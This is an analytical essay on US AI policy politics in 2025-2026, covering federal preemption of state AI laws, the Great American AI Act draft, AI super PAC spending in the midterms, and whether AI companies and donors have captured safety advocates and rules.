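Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict them from collecting or storing the personal information they would use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define an AI product differently. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one might have to withdraw from some states.

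CCIA's chief economist estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is weak evidence because it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

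The other main argument is about democracy. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California law on how to build it also affects voters in Ohio, who did not elect California's legislators. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a law from Denver, Sacramento, Tallahassee or Albany could become national regulation in practice. This reach also makes California attractive to small organizations, and people elsewhere can reasonably object to it.

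The White House says that state laws should not obstruct a national strategy for leading the world in AI. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors light regulation, also talks about winning the race against China.

The argument about democracy is strong for frontier models, and even some defenders of state laws accept part of it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said at the December debate that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he pointed out that states had acted because Congress had not. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years without setting a national standard to replace them.

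The complaint about conflicting rules has less force against the frontier laws, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's. A company that can report an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day deadline, and the Illinois audits don't conflict with anything in the other two states' laws. Schruers's example came from online safety, where state laws differ much more.

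### A federal draft that borrowed from California

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but critics replied that this was hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

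But the draft also took much of its content from those laws. The table compares the draft with SB 53, using descriptions from Tech Times and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| Subject | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
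| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The same |
| Independent audits | None | Every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Duration | No end date | Main duties expire after three years unless Congress renews them |

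The audits and the daily penalty would have made the draft much stricter than SB 53. A company that broke a rule for 30 days could have owed up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. The draft, which would have overridden SB 53, also contained a tougher audit requirement than the one SB 53's sponsors had lost nine months earlier, in September 2025.

This complicates the formula for net leverage, in which R is the expected loss from retaliation. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, R could easily have exceeded everything the California sponsors had gained. A federal law with SB 53's duties and compulsory audits might make R negative, because the reaction to the state law would have spread a stronger version nationwide. But the federal law's main duties could also lapse after three years, and states couldn't respond to new dangers in the meantime.

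Few advocates thought it was a good trade. Labor unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and one safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws it was not meant to cover.

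Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it protects state rules on children, AI users and states' own purchasing.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, which changed who would control the bill. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

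A federal floor would remove most of the threat to small organizations that work in the states, because stricter state laws would survive. It would also give the industry little of what it wanted, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law and someone would have to decide which of two different laws was "more protective".

Trahan's rewrite may not pass either. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, so they would need at least four Republican votes. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. For now, no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and the Justice Department's task force and the FTC's proposed statement are more immediate threats to those laws.

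### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants one national set of rules and says it opposes regulation that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development.

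The founders of the super PAC Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a political network backed by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races, including $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator skeptical of cryptocurrency. The spending against Brown aimed partly to make other politicians afraid of being targeted next. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that one of Leading the Future's strategists, Josh Vlasto, also works for Fairshake.

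Bores, a state assemblyman, was the obvious first target because he was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, and his RAISE Act had begun as one of the strictest frontier AI bills in the country. The first ads barely mentioned the bill and focused on his past job at Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was among Leading the Future's donors.

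Supporters of regulation responded with their own spending. Public First, a rival network with large contributions from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Brad Carson, who helped start Public First, called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Baumgartner and colleagues had found the same pattern in lobbying, where spending on one side of an issue tends to attract spending on the other.

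Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, was a supporter of the RAISE Act too, having co-sponsored it, and also campaigned on AI safety.

It is unclear whether the ads made Bores lose. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against the ads brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin's organization, Encode, had campaigned for the RAISE Act, so he had reason to call the attack a failure. He also left out the $15 million from Public First, which could explain Bores' rise in the polls just as well.

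The campaign against Bores is the form of retaliation that advocacy most clearly caused. Leading the Future targeted him because of his work on a bill that small groups had campaigned for. If he had not worked on AI, the network, which was founded to influence AI policy, would have had no reason to spend millions on a Manhattan primary. The network would probably have existed anyway, because its donors had a successful model to copy and more than a thousand state bills to worry about.

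### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for the AI groups' money vary by tens of millions of dollars. Some totals are the groups' own claims, while others come from reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The totals also cover different periods.

Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee told the FEC it had raised only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). In April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. But OpenSecrets, which tallies federal filings, had found just over $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

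Part of the difference may be money in the network's nonprofit arm, which can run issue ads without naming its donors. Another part may be money that was pledged but not received. NDTV Profit, which carried a Bloomberg report on the results, describes the $140 million as "committed", and the Brockmans later backed out of a second donation of $25 million. Politicians deciding in early 2026 whether to fear Leading the Future would have heard the larger number.

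The spending figures are just as mixed:

- Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. This is its own figure.
- Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit, which gives no source for the number.
- The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated this from federal filings before the general election.
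- AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cites.
- Another tracker, which uses federal filings up to 6 November, has $72.3 million. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides this into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation.

The last figure covers only independent expenditures, which are what a group spends on ads and other campaigning without coordinating with a candidate. It leaves out staff, overheads and most of what nonprofits spend on issue ads. Further federal reports were due on 3 December, so the totals from filings may rise.

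The side that wants more regulation spent more by either set of figures, which would have been hard to predict in August 2025. Much of its money came from inside the AI industry, so the election was not a contest between small nonprofits and rich companies.

### What the November results can show

Both networks claimed success in November. Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still uncalled. Public First supported 17, of whom ten won. Its winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both authors of state AI laws, who will enter the House in January 2027.

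Leading the Future's success rate of about 85 percent is weak evidence that its spending changed results, because most of its general-election money went to safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's network entered only three competitive general-election races, backing the Republican in each, and all three candidates lost.

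The largest of those defeats was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham according to Stan, or $3.2 million according to Gage's count of the filings.

But Republicans were losing almost everywhere, so one in a close race was likely to lose whatever the AI networks did. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in five states that Trump had carried by double digits, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*.

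Public First's results illustrate this best, because a single organization with one set of views supported candidates of both parties. The Democrats it supported won, and the Republicans mostly lost. If its money or message had been decisive, the two groups should have done about equally well, so the candidates' party explains the difference much better.

Two of the groups that spent money on attacks, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted ten candidates between them in the general election, including one they both targeted. All ten lost, but Gage warns against reading much into this because most of the targets were Republicans.

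Wiener's victory is weak evidence, for a similar reason. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But San Francisco was going to elect a Democrat, and Wiener had represented the city in the state senate for years. His win does show that writing SB 1047 and SB 53 didn't end his career. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, so voters at least didn't punish him for it.

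Anger about data centers is a third complication. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits the issue with helping Democrats in key races. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the Cato Institute cites two polls in which the subject appeared much less important. In one from October, less than 1 percent named it as the most important issue, and in the other it ranked tenth out of 11.

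Those results are compatible, because many people can care about something without choosing a candidate because of it. But most of the fights over data centers were about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and none of the laws that small safety groups helped to write covers those issues. A voter's opposition to a nearby data center doesn't show whether they think OpenAI should report a model's escape to the state. Safety groups benefited from this public mood, but they did little to create it and may not be able to direct it.

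### Were other legislators deterred?

Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors tougher AI rules, said in February 2026 that legislators in both parties were already "scared" of a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. Any effect of that fear is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write, and there is no spending to record when the threat alone deters them.

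The clearest case of a bill failing under pressure is Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah, where the pressure came from the White House. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. It passed a House committee with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably worried Utah's Republicans more than any super PAC could have, because it came from a president of their own party.

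The backlash did not deter Fiefia. He challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, criticized AI money during the campaign, and won in June with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027. His win is limited evidence from one primary in one state, but it was a useful example for other Republicans, who had more reason than Democrats to fear the administration.

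States also kept passing laws while Leading the Future was spending. Illinois adopted its audit requirement, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. Even politicians who accepted Leading the Future's help did not always adopt its views. The network spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation.

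After the Bores race, the network also began to lose donors. Brockman withdrew the second donation after his employees objected strongly to his role, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group, but his prediction fits what politicians did in the second half of 2026 better than Calidas's warning.

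The encouragement could fade. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and says it will spend again in 2028, when there may be no Democratic wave and voters may be focused on issues other than data centers. It also may not need to win many elections, because AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the vote. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage in Washington. With allies in dozens of safe seats, the network is well placed to help block a federal bill, though it has much less power to stop another state from copying California.

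## Have companies or donors captured the advocates and the rules?

AI companies and their staff pay for part of the campaign for AI safety rules, and some of the campaign's other donors are secret. This money plausibly determines which advocates can grow, though nobody has shown that it does. There is little evidence that large companies used the rules passed so far to keep out competitors, and California's new laws on AI auditors are too recent for anyone to know whether auditors will be lenient with their clients. The best evidence of *regulatory capture*, the bending of a rule to serve a private interest, is that companies got SB 53 weakened.

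### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. He thought a powerful industry would ask for barriers against new rivals instead of cash subsidies, because new rivals would claim a share of the subsidies. For example, import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although the refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash.

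Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. He estimated

weight limit = a + b × farm trucks + c × length of rail haul + d × good roads

George Stigler found in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroads mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results show that the rules fitted the interests of railroads and farmers, but not that either group obtained them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and a critic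 writing in ProMarket says he claimed too much.

The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To prove capture, a critic must say what the public interest required and show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it, toward what the industry wanted. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

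Wei, Ezell and colleagues adapted that standard to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They count corporate influence as capture only if it led to a bad outcome for the public through a specific channel, such as lobbying or hiring former officials. Lobbying for a useful rule therefore doesn't count. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies persuade officials to consider particular problems and solutions. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none.

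### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that large AI companies would capture the rules. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the bans because they sold more when the legal shops closed. Andreessen cast safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, who would profit from rules that start-ups and open-source developers could not afford to follow.

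Wilcox (2026) makes a similar charge against Anthropic in a partisan opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*. He argues that the company uses fear to turn Washington against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with its own closed models.

thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking publicly about the risk of extinction, which would make no sense if such warnings were marketing. That is a good reason to think the fear is sincere. But a company could believe the warnings and still prefer rules that hurt its rivals.

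Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest here, since it invests in AI companies and its founders helped fund Leading the Future. Wei and colleagues question whether accusations of capture are sincere when they serve the accuser's interests, and they cite the firm as an example. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes accusations of capture as a way for an industry to block regulation. A stake in the outcome does not make the firm's argument wrong, though.

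The best evidence against capture is in the laws themselves. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts new start-ups from nearly all of its duties, and the EU's extra duties depend on computing power. Most of the largest companies opposed SB 53, and their trade groups wanted it to cover small developers.

SB 53's exemption for small developers is weaker evidence against capture than it seems, because Stigler expected politicians to favor small firms even in rules that serve an industry. For example, the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. But the oil quotas also protected all refiners from outside competition, and SB 53 has no comparable barrier.

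A weaker form of the charge still holds, which is that compliance costs weigh less on the largest companies. If complying with SB 53 cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, but only 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman made the same point about drug trials and bank rules, which can be worth having even though large firms bear the cost more easily.

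Large companies can also gain from a law that requires what they already do. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said a company might want such a law because it would avoid new costs while its competitors had to catch up. SB 53 fits that description fairly well for Anthropic. But those competitors are mostly other large companies, such as xAI, which launched Grok 4 without a safety report. If safety reports are useful, making xAI publish them benefits both the public and Anthropic.

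The danger that companies would use AI policy to limit competition came up in only three of the interviews. One expert thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions. Another said companies weren't seeking such barriers because they hadn't yet commercialized their products successfully, which is no longer true of Anthropic.

The charge of capture could become stronger if Congress adopts Anthropic's newer proposals. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That is closer to the licensing Stigler worried about. When he wrote, the agency that licensed American airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on training models from a competitor's outputs. Both would hold back rivals directly,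 though there are also security reasons for them. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that some of Anthropic's competitors oppose stricter rules, so the whole industry does not share this plan.

SB 53's September 2025 amendments come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The governor's working group had stressed independent evaluation, and its view is a reasonable guide to what the public interest required. Wiener still dropped the audits, apparently in response to the bill's opponents. The evidence for capture is incomplete because Wiener may have been trying to satisfy Newsom, and a single compromise is not a repeated pattern. But model providers' private access to the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice raises a similar concern. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also treats the companies' influence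 over regulation as the main threat.

### Who pays the advocates?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who know little about AI tend to seek expertise from the dominant companies. Nonprofits could give them another source, but that helps less if the nonprofits depend on the same companies. Crozier (2026) alleges such dependence in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

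Two early investors in Anthropic are also among the largest funders of AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest donor to Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gave the Center for AI Safety several million dollars in 2022 and 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, helped found the Future of Life Institute, and supplies much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant money. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* names the fund and the institute as supporters of Encode. The article is hostile to these groups, but it relies on public disclosures for this claim.

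There are also personal ties. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) The Future of Life Institute depends less on AI wealth. Most of its money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then valued at about $665 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

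Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, has the most direct connection to an AI company. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) shows that Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the total by 30 June. The July gift could have raised Anthropic's share to about 40 percent at most. Scripps News puts that share at half, apparently because it compared both gifts with the June total.

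Anthropic barred the group from using either gift to influence elections, but the restriction has limited effect because money is interchangeable. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, it can use Anthropic's money for that and spend the other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

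The public doesn't know who some of the other donors are. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs, which would normally have to disclose where their money came from. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but that is a poor defense for a group that lists transparency among its top priorities. Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, although its offshoot Build American AI does not have to, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

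Anthropic denies that it is buying favorable rules. When it announced the February gift, Anthropic (2026) said that good policy would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026, with Bores and Wiener receiving the most, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. An Anthropic spokesperson said employees make political donations as private citizens, but their beliefs are hard to separate from the company's interests because Anthropic supports the same kind of law as Bores and Wiener.

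Donations from other companies' staff are easier to interpret. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, said the group had received money from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Mission Local reports that one DeepMind engineer gave Public First $250,000. OpenAI and Google had opposed SB 53, so the donors' beliefs explain these gifts better than their employers' interests do. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) also reports that AI researchers sometimes want different policies than their employers do. Donors told Curi they mainly feared that industry spending would silence candidates.

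Curi puts election spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million for the 2026 cycle. Some critics use much larger numbers. A Bull Moose Project report counted $37.8 billion in pledges from a "doomer" donor network. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls a New York Post article about that report deceptive. Transformer had estimated that Anthropic's seven founders would give away the same amount, $37.8 billion, if they kept a promise to donate 80 percent of their wealth. They had not reserved that money for AI safety or politics.

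Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's donations to those of OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, for a total of more than $180 million. The total shows how much a few rich donors spend on politics, but it is a poor guide to who has captured the rules, because Anthropic and the other donors spent against each other.

### Have advocates opposed their funders?

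The advocates have sometimes opposed their funders' interests. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models, which could have hurt Anthropic and therefore Tallinn's investment in it. In 2024 Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund backed a version of SB 1047 that Anthropic would not support until Wiener weakened it. Transformer criticized Public First Action even though the two share many supporters.

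These examples mostly concern Anthropic's investors, so they don't show that a group will oppose Anthropic after taking money from the company itself. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development 12 days after it announced its first gift to Public First Action. If the group publicly criticized that decision, it would be good evidence of its independence.

Donors can influence a field by choosing whom to fund, without asking anyone to change their mind. A former congressional staffer cited by Wei and colleagues said companies can fund people who already agree with them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She may be wrong about the motive, since a funder could doubt that her group's methods work. But if donors mostly fund groups that want transparency rather than groups that want to stop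 development, the moderate groups will have more staff and more meetings with legislators, even if everyone involved is sincere.

In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that because Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, a rush of money from AI company employees could lock in their current strategy and provoke a backlash. He points to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran ads against Representative Trahan over her draft federal bill. The ads attacked preemption and ignored what Leicht, who liked the draft and admits his bias, considers real safety gains. He attributes the group's position partly to its alliance with labor unions and child safety groups, so its allies may have influenced it more than its donors did.

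Much more money is coming. Anthropic's founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company has also promised a charitable fund 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic won't let the fund use those shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees face no such limit, but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If safety groups come to rely on these donations, any rule that lowers Anthropic's share price will also reduce the groups' income.

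### Will auditors go easy on AI companies?

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics fear that the laws will create a market for friendly auditors.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, relies on private bodies to do some of a regulator's work. In its 2025 version, the attorney general would approve these bodies, and they would certify AI models that met their standards. A developer sued over an injury or damage could use the certificate as a defense. The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required auditors to join a public state register and gave people a way to report misconduct. Legislators had another year to amend both bills, so the signed laws may differ from these details.

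*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports governance by private bodies. It argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from AI companies and from industries that AI threatens, such as law, health care and the media.

But private certifiers need customers, so if developers can choose their certifier, a lenient one may attract more business than a strict one. The promise of a defense in court makes an easily obtained certificate more valuable. Wei and colleagues include private regulators among the intermediaries that companies can use to influence policy.

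An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that companies can capture the auditors they pay, and that better rules can reduce this danger. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the plants polluted less.

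The 2025 version of SB 813 had a weaker safeguard. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence from the AI industry or certified a model that later caused significant harm. That could deter the worst conduct, but a body could be too lenient for years before a disaster exposed it. Both 2025 versions left the choice of auditor to the developer.

The companies' support is weak evidence of capture. OpenAI may have wanted protection from lawsuits, or the attack on Hugging Face may have persuaded it that outside checks were necessary. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, showing capture would require evidence that auditors approved unsafe models and that companies had sought this result. The state could look for such evidence by secretly retesting certified models and recording whether developers leave auditors who fail their models.

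Nonprofits that test models would gain paying customers from audit laws, so they could have both moral and financial reasons to support them. Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could then still depend on donations from people who own them.

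### Are these organizations still small?

Public First Action had raised at least $100 million by late July, counting Anthropic's second gift. That is a large sum in politics, where the group competes, and not far below the $140 million that Leading the Future claimed in April. It is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies the group wants to regulate, but the same is true of almost every nonprofit's funding.

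The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify as small or large. Buterin's gift made it rich for a nonprofit, yet the EU lobbying spending it reportedly declared would pay for only a small office. Encode and the Secure AI Project fit the description of a small organization much better, even if some of their money comes from people who profit from AI.

Public First Action was still new in February 2026, after the AI Act and SB 53 had become law, so its money cannot explain either law. Its election campaigns are evidence of what a well-funded organization can do, but a poor guide to what a group with a few staff could achieve without that money.
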